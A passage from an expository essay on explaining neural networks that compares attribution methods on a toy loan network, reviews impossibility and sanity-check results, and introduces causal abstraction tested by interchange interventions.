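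The claim that a less unifying set is good enough is hard to reconcile with Kitcher's view that successful explanations "earn that title because they belong to a set of explanations", namely the set that best systematises our beliefs. He needs this strict condition because we can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow, yet the shadow doesn't explain the height. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts, Kitcher excludes the shadow calculation because we already derive the sizes of things, including things without shadows, from how they came into being. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions. If belonging to a less unifying set were enough, the shadow would count as an explanation of the height, though a worse one.

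Prasetya therefore has the better reading of unificationism, but this matters only to people who accept the theory, and the theory has problems. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Newton's laws let us derive the planets' present motions from their future ones as economically as the reverse, but we don't usually think that the future explains the present.

Erasmus and Brunet are right that theories about networks can unify. But a theory of gradient descent explains how networks learn in general, not why the patient's scan got its grade.

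Treating the weights as values that fill blanks in a pattern, as masses do in Newton's laws, doesn't make the trace a better explanation. One short formula for a layer would then cover every feedforward network, but it would exclude almost nothing. Freeborn cites a theorem that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. With suitable weights, the formula could therefore produce almost any grade for any scan, while Newton's laws rule out most of the orbits we can imagine. Prasetya's verdict on the list of weights stands either way, but it leaves open whether a particular network also has a shorter explanation.

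### Explaining and understanding

Erasmus and colleagues think that much of the confusion comes from treating explanation and understanding as the same thing. To understand something, a person needs an explanation and has to grasp it, which depends on what they know and how much they can hold in mind. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist doesn't. A network can therefore be too complex for someone to understand even though it can be explained.

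This distinction is useful, but it doesn't remove the worry about trust. A doctor who can't follow 11 million weights isn't helped by learning that they are an explanation. If we replace "less explainable" with "less understandable" in the original argument, its conclusion is almost as troubling.

As a remedy, Erasmus and colleagues propose *interpretation*, which they define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. An interpretation can be local, covering only some cases. If a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, "it returns its input" is simple and exact for positive inputs but wrong for −1. An interpretation can also be approximate, as when someone trains a small decision tree to imitate the network.

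Páez would give up the word "explanation" and aim directly at understanding, which he treats as an ability. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't understand how. People who understand a system can say what would have happened if things had been different, and they can often predict, repair or exploit it. These abilities can be tested, unlike a feeling of insight. Páez also accepts explanations that are not strictly true. A *surrogate model*, such as a short list of if-then rules that imitates the network, only has to be "true enough" for its users' purposes.

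The evidence that Páez cites is mixed. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw rules explaining a system's advice got better at identifying the factor that had decided it, but not at predicting the advice in new situations, which is closer to what Páez means by understanding. A test of ability can also miss a misunderstanding if its cases are too narrow. The doctor who is misled by the heat map over the lump could pass if every case came from the hospital whose scanner leaves the line.

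Páez assumes that any surrogate must be false, and quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would be the original model. The loan network is a counterexample, at least for behaviour, because the rule that it requires both inputs describes it exactly without referring to any weights. A short explanation can therefore be exact if the network's behaviour is simple enough.

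### Real regularities, learned in fragments

Freeborn asks how often networks are simple in this way. His *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that they often track real regularities in the world, but usually through a patchwork of rules that each work in some cases rather than a few principles that work in all of them. He compares this patchwork to what the philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a "monstrous" theory, whose parts are so unconnected that evidence for one doesn't support the others.

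One of Freeborn's examples is a small transformer that learns to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 110 and 5, the sum is 115 and the answer is 2. He trained the network on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered nearly all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. At this stage, an observer who saw it answer one pair correctly could infer little about the next. After many more training steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply until it was almost perfect, an effect known as *grokking*.

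To see what had changed, Freeborn broke down the network's scores for each possible answer into regular waves, as a sound can be broken down into pure tones. The scores were concentrated in a few waves, as we would expect if they depended only on the sum of the two numbers, whereas memorised answers would need a broad mixture. Nanda and colleagues had earlier worked out that a similar network treats numbers as rotations. A turn of 110/113 of a circle followed by a turn of 5/113 makes one full circle and 2/113 more, so the remainder, 2, appears without any division.

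Every answer had a complete trace throughout training. But early on, the rule "add and take the remainder" described the network's answers only for pairs it had seen, and by the end it described the answers for nearly all pairs. The rule describes the network's behaviour, while the account in terms of rotations is meant to explain how the network computes its answers internally.

Freeborn attributes the change to the task having a simple rule to find and to a training penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions. Without such conditions, little in the training pushes a network to reorganise once it has reached a low error with a patchwork. As an example, he cites a study of arithmetic in language models by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising the answers or applying the general rule. His own four worked examples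 can't show how common fragmentation is, because he chose them for their clarity and in most of them the network did learn something general. The evidence that it is common comes mainly from other people's studies.

### A trace always exists, but a short account may not

Each output of a trained network has a complete explanation, in the sense that anyone with the weights and the input can derive the output step by step. More layers make the derivation longer but never impossible. Whether the network also has an explanation that is both short and general is still an open question.

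Some networks' outputs have no short explanation. Freeborn cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which networks learned random labels perfectly. Suppose we toss a coin for each of 10,000 scans and train a network until it reproduces every result. We can trace how the network computes each output, but there is almost certainly no account of the 10,000 answers that is much shorter, measured in bits, than the list of tosses.

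The breast-density network must be better organised than that, because its grades agree with experts' grades on scans that were not in its training data. Nobody in this debate offers a short statement of what it has learned. A natural candidate would be "It gives higher grades to scans with more white tissue", which researchers could test by altering the images.

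## What do attribution scores and exact conditions reveal about the cause of a prediction?

A complete trace of a network's arithmetic is too long to read, so most explanation methods only score how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. This set of scores is called an *attribution*. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map, and for a loan application as a ranked list of factors. The many methods that produce these scores often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of features and 0 no relation.

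### Four sets of scores for one approval

The methods can disagree even when we know everything about the network. In the loan network, for example, the applicant (1, 1) has both a verified income and a favoured postcode. We want to explain h = ReLU(2a + b − 2), which is 1 for this applicant. Most methods also need a *baseline*, an input that stands for missing information. Here it is (0, 0), where h is 0.

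The *gradient* method measures how fast h changes when one input changes slightly. At (1, 1) the hidden unit is on, so h = 2a + b − 2. Its slope is 2 for income and 1 for postcode.

*Occlusion* measures how much h falls when we replace one input with its baseline value. Without income, h is ReLU(0 + 1 − 2) = 0, so it falls by 1. Without postcode, h is ReLU(2 + 0 − 2) = 0, so it again falls by 1.

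*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The features join one at a time, and a feature's score is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. Whichever of income and postcode joins first leaves h at 0, and the other then raises it to 1. Each feature adds 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so each scores 1/2. SHAP is a popular method that applies this idea to predictions.

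*Integrated gradients* add up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. A fraction t of the way along, the input is (t, t) and the weighted sum is 3t − 2. The unit is off until t reaches 2/3. Over the last third of the line, the slope is 2 for income and 1 for postcode, so their scores are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and 1 × 1/3 = 1/3.

| Method | Question | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
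| Gradient | How fast does h respond to a tiny change? | 2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | How much of h do we lose without this input? | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | How much does this input add on average, over all orders? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the rise from the baseline comes from this input? | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A fifth method, *LIME*, makes many copies of the input with random features removed and fits a weighted sum that approximates the network on those copies. Copies that resemble the original count more in the fit. The user chooses how much more, so LIME has no single answer for the loan network.

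All four calculations are correct. They disagree because producing the one unit of h takes both inputs. Occlusion assigns the whole unit to each input, so its scores add up to 2. Shapley values and integrated gradients are *complete*, meaning that their scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so they have to split the unit. Nothing in the network determines how to split it. The gradient doesn't measure the effect of removing an input. Its score for income is 2, but removing income lowers h by only 1.

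The methods also differ in which facts about the network they use. If we replace the hidden unit with ReLU(a + b − 1), which makes the same decisions, the occlusion and Shapley scores stay the same because they depend only on the four possible applicants. The gradient changes to (1, 1) and the integrated gradients to (1/2, 1/2). These two methods depend on the formula itself, but they evaluate it at inputs such as (0.8, 0.8), which no applicant can have because a postcode is either favoured or not.

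Changing the baseline can affect attribution scores more than changing the method. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give income 1 and postcode 0 when the baseline is (0, 1), an applicant from a favoured postcode without a verified income. With a baseline of (1, 0), they all give income 0 and postcode 1. A baseline is therefore the numerical version of the comparison in a contrastive question.

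Even with an agreed baseline population, SHAP needs a rule for what the network receives when a feature is missing. Suppose a bank codes each applicant's income and postcode as 0 or 1, half of its applicants are (1, 1) and half are (0, 0), and its network outputs the income value. The average output is 1/2, so the scores for the applicant (1, 1) must explain the remaining 1/2. One rule fills in a missing income at random from all applicants, which gives income a score of 1/2 and postcode 0. Another fills it in only from applicants with the same postcode. Under this rule the postcode reveals the income, so each feature scores 1/4, although the network does not use postcode. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent. The first rule is better for finding what caused a prediction, because the second mixes what the network does with what we can infer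 from the data.

### Eight methods, one formula

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that these methods have more in common than their different origins suggest. Eight of them look for a simple model that imitates the network around one input:

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

Here f is the network and x₀ is the input. G is a set of simple models, which for all eight methods are weighted sums of the features. The random quantity ξ alters the input, and its distribution Z defines the *neighbourhood* in which g must imitate f. The loss ℓ penalises mismatches between f and g, and E averages the loss over the neighbourhood. The weights of the best imitation g* are the attribution scores.

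| Method | How it alters the input | What the weighted sum has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | Adds random noise from a bell curve | The network's outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds the same kind of noise | The network's slopes |
| Gradient | Adds the same kind of noise, shrinking towards zero | The network's slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies all features by one random number between 0 and 1 | The network's slopes |
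| Gradient × input | Does the same, with the number ever closer to 1 | The network's slopes |
| LIME | Sets random features to zero, favouring copies close to the original | The network's outputs |
| KernelSHAP (a form of SHAP) | Sets random features to zero, with weights from the Shapley formula | The network's outputs |
| Occlusion | Sets one random feature to zero | The fall in the network's output |

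We can check two rows on the loan network. For integrated gradients, the slopes are (2, 1) on a third of the line and (0, 0) on the rest. Under a squared penalty, the best single pair of numbers is their average along the line, (2/3, 1/3). KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the copies with all features or none, so the imitation must return 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), and its two weights must add up to 1. The network returns 0 when only one feature is present, so the remaining penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when both weights are 1/2.

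In this framework, methods disagree because they imitate the same network over different neighbourhoods or by different standards. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation g* imitates the network in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d.

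The proof uses the input where g* is most wrong. The error there is at least d, because d is the worst error of the best possible simple model. The new neighbourhood consists of the points on the straight line from x₀ to that input.

For the loan network, the weighted sum 2a + b − 2 is exact near (1, 1), but at (0, 0) it gives −2 where the network gives 0. Other weighted sums do better overall, but every one differs from h by at least 1/4 for at least one applicant. The best is a/2 + b/2 − 1/4, which is off by exactly 1/4 for all four applicants.

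The theorem is modest, since nobody expects a local imitation to work far away, but it shows that asking for the best explanation makes no sense until someone has said which changes to the input matter. For example, an applicant who might raise their income by 5% needs a different neighbourhood from one who wants to know whether the bank used their postcode.

Han and colleagues also suggest that if the network is a weighted sum, an explanation should recover its weights. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by its input. Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for yes-or-no inputs, where slopes have no meaning. In the loan network, this recommendation excludes the scores (2, 1) and (2/3, 1/3) but leaves both (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2).

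We can't use tests to choose between methods either if the tests favour some from the start. Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and checked how well each method identified unimportant features. When they set those features to zero, the methods that multiply the input by zeros or by a shrinking factor did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best.

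The formula does not specify the neighbourhood, the loss, the way to combine the alteration with the input, or the set G. All the framework's assumptions about people are in G, and Han and colleagues say it is unclear what makes a model interpretable to people. A weighted sum of 20 features is simple to a statistician but may not be to an applicant. The formula excludes some popular methods, such as Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, partly because some of these can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

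Later unifications are broader but looser. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the comparison to methods that score training examples or internal parts of the network. Leaving out one training example and retraining, for instance, is occlusion applied to the data. They find that the same techniques recur, namely perturbation, gradients and linear approximation, but they don't reduce all the methods to one formula. Sarpong and Commey include layer-wise relevance propagation by sorting methods according to five choices:

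- what the absence of a feature means;
- what baseline to compare with;
- what path to take from the baseline to the input;
- which altered inputs count as nearby;
- what quantity to pass back through the layers.

They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report these choices along with the scores.

### What the scores can't establish

People usually want to use an attribution to learn about other inputs, such as whether a higher income would help or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that people can't reliably use scores from many methods to answer such questions. Their theorem covers complete methods that are also *linear*, meaning that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score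 depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

The trouble with completeness is easy to see with a single feature. Suppose a network scores applicants by income alone, giving 0 to someone with no income and 1 to someone with $50,000. A complete method must give income a score of 1 for the second applicant, whether the network's output would rise or fall at $51,000, because the score depends only on the two endpoints. The proof for more features is similar. We can fix any behaviour near the applicant, then bend the function further away until the attribution takes any value we like. ReLU networks can make the necessary bends. So for any rule that infers the network's behaviour from the scores, the guaranteed rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which is no better than ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

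This result covers the worst case, and attribution scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but were also close to guessing on images. The gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes, since it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on the altered inputs and checking the outputs. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't apply to the loan network. Following the advice there means trying four inputs.

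Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person could learn with certainty from an explanation. The person knows what kind of function the model is and sees one prediction. An explanation is *informative* if it further narrows down how the model could treat other cases. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the person knows only that the function is differentiable, because a tiny change to the function near one point can change the slope there without changing its predictions on any finite set of other cases. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help. Both methods become informative once the person knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its slope can't change quickly or that the tree has a limited depth.

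Certainty is a demanding standard, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some functions improbable without ruling them out. But an applicant who receives a list of scores usually gets no assurance that the network is simple, and without that assurance the scores guarantee nothing about other cases.

Correlated features cause a separate problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance and prove that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be all of the following:

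- faithful, so that it matches the order of importance in the model;
- stable, so that it stays the same after retraining with a different random seed;
- complete, so that it ranks every feature above or below every other.

If one training run produces a model that relies more on income and another produces one that relies more on the ratio of debt to income, a faithful and complete ranking must change between them, so it can't be stable. ("Complete" here has a different meaning from the one for scores that add up.) Caraker and colleagues found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, each of these two features ranks first in about half of 20 retrained models, so the reason on a refusal notice can depend on the random seed. They propose averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties where the features are interchangeable.

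Whether this instability is a fault in the explanation depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe. If two networks rely on different features, faithful explanations of them should differ. An average over 25 networks is useful to a scientist studying the data, but the bank used one particular network to refuse the applicant, and the average may not describe that network. The instability gives the bank reason to worry about its choice of network.

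*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can succeed. It uses this result to motivate networks that compute group scores themselves. In the loan network, a single score of 1 for "income and postcode together" describes all four decisions, which no pair of separate scores does.

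### Testing whether attributions track the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if we destroy what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the heat maps before and after. They randomized all the layers at once, one after another until all were random, or only one layer at a time. In a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. Some other methods failed the test. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from guided backpropagation, a modified version of the gradient method, were independent of the weights, although the method had done well on other measures. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels and checks that its maps differ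 from those of the original network.

These tests changed how researchers evaluate heat maps, but their results depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and produced maps that looked clearly different from those of a random network, so it passed. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is right, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong features.

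Researchers also commonly test attributions by removing or restoring the highest-scoring features and measuring how the output changes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that on two common tests of this kind, deletion and insertion, the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on whether removed features are replaced with, for example, noise or a plausible filling-in of the picture. Different measures can also give conflicting results. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports nine measures for one comparison of two methods on about 1,480 cases. One method did better on two measures, the other did better on three, and there was no reliable difference on the remaining four.

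A removal test can also mislead by changing how the network reaches its answer. Suppose a network recognises a dog from its head, and an explanation method searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the answer "dog". It might find a patch of fur that produces the same answer through different hidden units, so the patch wouldn't explain the original prediction. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests for this by checking whether the output still depends on the internal features that originally produced it. It also looks for cases where evidence for the answer appears without any image content.

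*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition that addresses several of these problems. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. For the loan network, setting the income to 0 is a fair test because some applicants have no verified income, but setting it to 0.8 is not. The definition usefully requires people to specify which interventions they mean. Most tests with grey squares on an ordinary image classifier would fail the condition about training.

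Even popular attribution methods give mixed results when compared directly with interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP scores of 116 features inside a language model with the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. When the scores came from a feedforward network, the correlation between the size of a score and the size of the effect was about 0.28. The sign of a score was not reliably related to the direction of the effect. A person using these scores would have a slight idea of which features mattered, but would not know whether they pushed the output up or down.

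### From the network to the world

Researchers also use attributions to learn about diseases, climates and economies, assuming that an accurate network must have learned how these work. Oh and Jin argue that accuracy doesn't guarantee this, even when the explanation is faithful to the network. Reliability measures how well the network's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the network, but neither measures whether the network's inner workings match those of the world.

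They support this with three cases. The chest X-ray networks that relied on left–right markers lost about half their performance at new hospitals, so testing on new data exposed the fault. Reliance on patient positioning is harder to detect. If sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital researchers can reach, a network that relies on posture passes the same tests as one that relies on signs of disease. Only a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two networks, and someone has to know enough about the disease to look for such a patient or alter an image to create one. In the last case, two networks match the world on every possible input, but only one works the way the world does. A scientist with either network would have the same evidence of reliability and faithfulness.

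Oh and Jin consider the reply that we could build causal knowledge into the network. They answer that this knowledge would come from the builder, so we wouldn't have discovered it through the explanation. They accept that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by other means.

The argument is sound, although much of it applies to any theory that scientists have tested only by its predictions. But the argument doesn't count against explanations of the network itself. A faithful account of the loan network shows that a postcode contributed to a refusal, which the applicant can use in a complaint. It doesn't show that living there makes anyone less likely to repay, so a bank that defended its rule on that ground would need separate evidence.

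### Conditions that guarantee a decision

Scores measured from the baseline (0, 0) don't explain why the applicant (1, 0) was refused. The value of h is 0 for both inputs, so occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give income and postcode scores of 0, even though the network refused because of an unfavoured postcode. An alternative is to find which input values guarantee the decision, whatever the others are. With b = 0, the sum 2a + b − 2 can't exceed 0 for any permitted value of a, so this postcode alone guarantees a refusal.

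A set of values with this property is a *sufficient condition*. It is *minimal* if no value in it can be dropped. The loan network has these:

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | refusal | a = 0; or b = 0 |
| (0, 1) | refusal | a = 0 |
| (1, 0) | refusal | b = 0 |
| (1, 1) | approval | a = 1 and b = 1 |

Such conditions can distinguish rules that produce the same scores. Suppose another network approves anyone with either a verified income or a favoured postcode, with an output of 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. For the applicant (1, 1), whichever feature joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the Shapley scores are again 1/2 and 1/2. The sufficient conditions differ, however, because either value alone now guarantees approval.

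Exact conditions also support conclusions about other cases, which most attributions don't. Günther and colleagues analyse *anchors*, which are rules such as "if the income is verified, the network approves". A rule's *precision* is the share of matching cases for which it is right. A rule with a precision of 1 is informative even about arbitrarily deep decision trees, because it determines the prediction for every case it covers. A rule with a precision below 1 is uninformative about such trees. Suppose 490 of the 500 applicants with a verified income also have a favoured postcode, and the network rejects the other ten. The income rule then has a precision of 98%, but it is wrong for the ten applicants who most need to know that the postcode matters.

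Günther and colleagues find a similar divide among counterfactuals. A counterfactual that is provably the nearest input with a different decision is informative because it implies that no smaller change would have worked. The applicant (0, 0), for example, would learn that verifying an income is not enough. In practice, software searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so a smaller change might have worked.

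Sufficient conditions aren't always unique, as the table's first row shows. The rule "if x then y else z" is a more awkward example. When all three inputs are true, x and y together guarantee a yes, but so do y and z. The second condition is exact and as short as the first, yet it omits x, which determines whether the rule uses y or z. A condition can therefore guarantee the output without describing how the network computed it.

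### The cost of exactness

It is harder to confirm that a proposed condition is sufficient than to refute it, because we have to rule out every exception instead of finding just one. If 10 of 30 yes-or-no features are fixed, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to fill in the rest. If 100 of 784 black-or-white pixels are fixed, there are 2⁶⁸⁴ ways, too many for any computer to try.

Cleverer methods avoid trying every case, but hard cases are likely to remain. A ReLU unit can compute "both", as one does in the loan network, and others can compute "either" and "not", so a network can represent any logical formula. Such a network refuses every input exactly when its formula can never be true. Checking this is the complement of the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a formula can be true, and no known method is fast for all formulas.

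Finding a minimal condition takes one such check per feature. We start with all the values fixed, release them one at a time, and keep a value free if the decision is still guaranteed. Finding the *smallest* condition is harder still, because the result can depend on the order of release, and there are 2ⁿ subsets of the n features to consider.

For ReLU networks, the flat-sided regions described earlier offer a way to organise the search. Within each region the network is a single linear formula, so standard methods for linear inequalities can determine what it does there. But there can be a very large number of regions, since n hidden units have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, although many never occur. According to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026), one parallel algorithm can list all the regions for networks with thousands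 of units. Most modern networks are at least ten times larger, and even a small network can have too many regions to list.

Woods and colleagues avoid the full list by starting from the region that contains the input. To explain why the network made a decision, their method does the following:

1. It runs the network and records which units are on.
2. It writes one inequality for each unit, which together define the region.
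3. It adds inequalities stating that the chosen output beats the alternatives.
4. It removes every inequality that the others already imply, which takes one small optimisation problem each.

For the applicant (1, 1), the hidden unit is on, which gives 2a + b > 2. The condition for approval, h > 0, is the same inequality, so the method drops the duplicate and returns 2a + b > 2.

To explain why the network did not make some other decision, the method first checks whether that decision is possible anywhere in the same region. If it isn't, the method switches one unit in the recorded pattern, then two, and so on, until it reaches a region where the decision is possible. The explanation is the set of inequalities that separate the two regions. For the applicant (0, 1), approval is impossible while the unit is off. Switching it on leads to the region 2a + b > 2, so the applicant was not approved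 because 2a + b was not above 2.

These explanations are exact, unlike a decision tree trained to imitate the network. But the conditions in a "why" explanation can be much stricter than necessary, because they describe only the input's own region, while the same decision may hold in many others. They can also include an inequality from a unit that has no influence on the output. The "why not" search counts switched units, which doesn't measure how large a change a person would have to make. In the worst case it has to go through all 2ⁿ patterns, though Woods and colleagues expect it to stop much sooner in practice. They discuss the method only in theory, without trials on users, and haven't yet extended it to convolutional networks.

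Length is the more serious problem. The digit-recognising network from the first section has 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and ten possible answers. Before trimming, a "why" explanation consists of 512 inequalities for the units and nine for the answer, each with up to 784 weights. That makes about 408,000 numbers, slightly more than the network contains. Woods and colleagues suggest listing the corners of the region instead, or training networks with many zero weights. Listing corners is practical only with a handful of inputs, because even a cube in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them.

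A minimal set of pixel values would be shorter but still hard to use as a reason. An applicant can dispute "your postcode is not on the list", but few doctors could defend or dispute a diagnosis based on the values of 90 particular pixels.

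## Can interventions show that hidden units stand for human concepts?

Doctors justify a diagnosis by pointing to features such as the ragged edge of a lump, not to 90 pixel values. If a group of hidden units stood for "ragged edge" and the diagnosis depended on them, an explanation could use the doctor's concept and still be faithful to the network's internal computation. Correlation between the units and the concept is not enough to show this. In a network that decides loans, for example, a unit can copy the income input perfectly and have no effect on who gets a loan. Researchers therefore change the hidden values and check whether the output changes as it would if the units stood for the concept.

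### Intervening and translating

To run this check, we need to know what the output should be after each change. We can calculate it from a simpler *causal model*, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1:

- B₁ is 1 if inputs 1 and 2 match, and 0 if they differ.
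- B₂ is 1 if inputs 3 and 4 match, and 0 if they differ.
- C is 1, meaning "yes", if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0, meaning "no", otherwise.

The answer is yes for (1, 1, 0, 0) because both pairs match, and for (1, 0, 0, 1) because both pairs differ. The answer is no for (1, 1, 0, 1) because only the first pair matches. Psychologists use a version of this task with pictures to test abstract thinking, and so far humans and chimpanzees have passed it but pigeons have not.

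The circuit is a *causal abstraction* of a network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its state into the circuit's variables. In the other, we translate the intervention first, carry it out on the circuit, and let the circuit run. In symbols:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the circuit, and i is an intervention on the network. Lᵢ is the network after that intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. τ translates the network's values into the circuit's, and ω translates the intervention. The equation has to hold for every intervention in a chosen set. If we only give the network an input, the equation means only that the network and the circuit agree in ordinary use.

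In the simplest kind of translation, each variable of the circuit has its own group of units, and the groups don't overlap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal Abstraction* that we can always break such a translation into three steps. We ignore some units, merge each remaining group into one variable, and then treat several values of that variable as the same.

### The sameness network

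Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a network that implements the circuit. This *sameness network* has four inputs and two hidden layers of four units. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second layer compares the pairs:

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)  k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)  k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

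The output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄),

and the answer is yes when y is 0 and no when y is above 0.

If the first pair match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two units is 1 and the other is 0. Units 3 and 4 treat the second pair in the same way, so there are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | k₁ + k₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
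| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The weight of −0.99 handles inputs other than 0 and 1. With (2, 0, 1, 0), for example, both pairs differ, but by different amounts, so k₁ + k₂ is 1. The last two terms subtract 2.97 from that sum, and the answer is correctly yes.

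The hypothesis is that units 1 and 2 together encode B₁ and units 3 and 4 together encode B₂. We can test it with an *interchange intervention*, which runs the network on one input, the *base*, but replaces some hidden values with those from another input, the *source*. For example, the network normally answers yes on the base (1, 1, 0, 0). On the source (1, 0, 0, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. When we put these values into the base run, y becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer changes to no. In the circuit, the same swap changes B₁ from 1 to 0 and leaves B₂ at 1, which also gives a no.

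A more demanding test keeps the same source but uses (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base. The network normally answers no to both inputs. After the swap, the first layer's values are (1, 0, 0, 1), as if both pairs differed, and y is 0. The network now answers yes, as it should if it compares one judgement about sameness with another.

With 16 possible inputs, each pair of units has 256 combinations of base and source, and all of them agree with the circuit. We can tell without trying each one because the second layer uses h₁ and h₂ only through their sum, which is always 0 when the first pair match and 1 when they differ.

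Testing only inputs and outputs could not have confirmed the hypothesis, because a rival circuit that compares input 1 with input 3 and input 2 with input 4 gives the same answers on all 16 input combinations. Both circuits output yes exactly when an even number of inputs are 1. The first swap above distinguishes them. Inputs 1 and 3 differ in both the base and the source, so if units 1 and 2 encoded "inputs 1 and 3 match", swapping those units' values would not change the answer, but it changed from yes to no. No other group of first-layer units can encode the rival's variable, because all four units are 0 for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), and inputs 1 and 3 match only in the first.

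The hypothesis can fail when we set the units to a combination of values that no input produces. Suppose we take h₁ = h₂ to mean that the first pair match, and then set both units to 1, which no input does. If the second pair also match, the answer should be yes, but y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the answer is no. Interchange interventions avoid this problem as long as we swap the whole group of units, because they then give the group only combinations of values that some input produces.

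### What it takes to stand for something

Geiger, Harding and Icard list three requirements for a part of a system to represent a property:

- It carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform its task.
- It can be wrong about the property.

Units 1 and 2 of the sameness network meet all three requirements. Their values depend on whether the first pair match, the output depends on their values, and in the first swap they had the values for "differ" even though the first pair in the base input matched. An unused copy of the income input meets only the first requirement.

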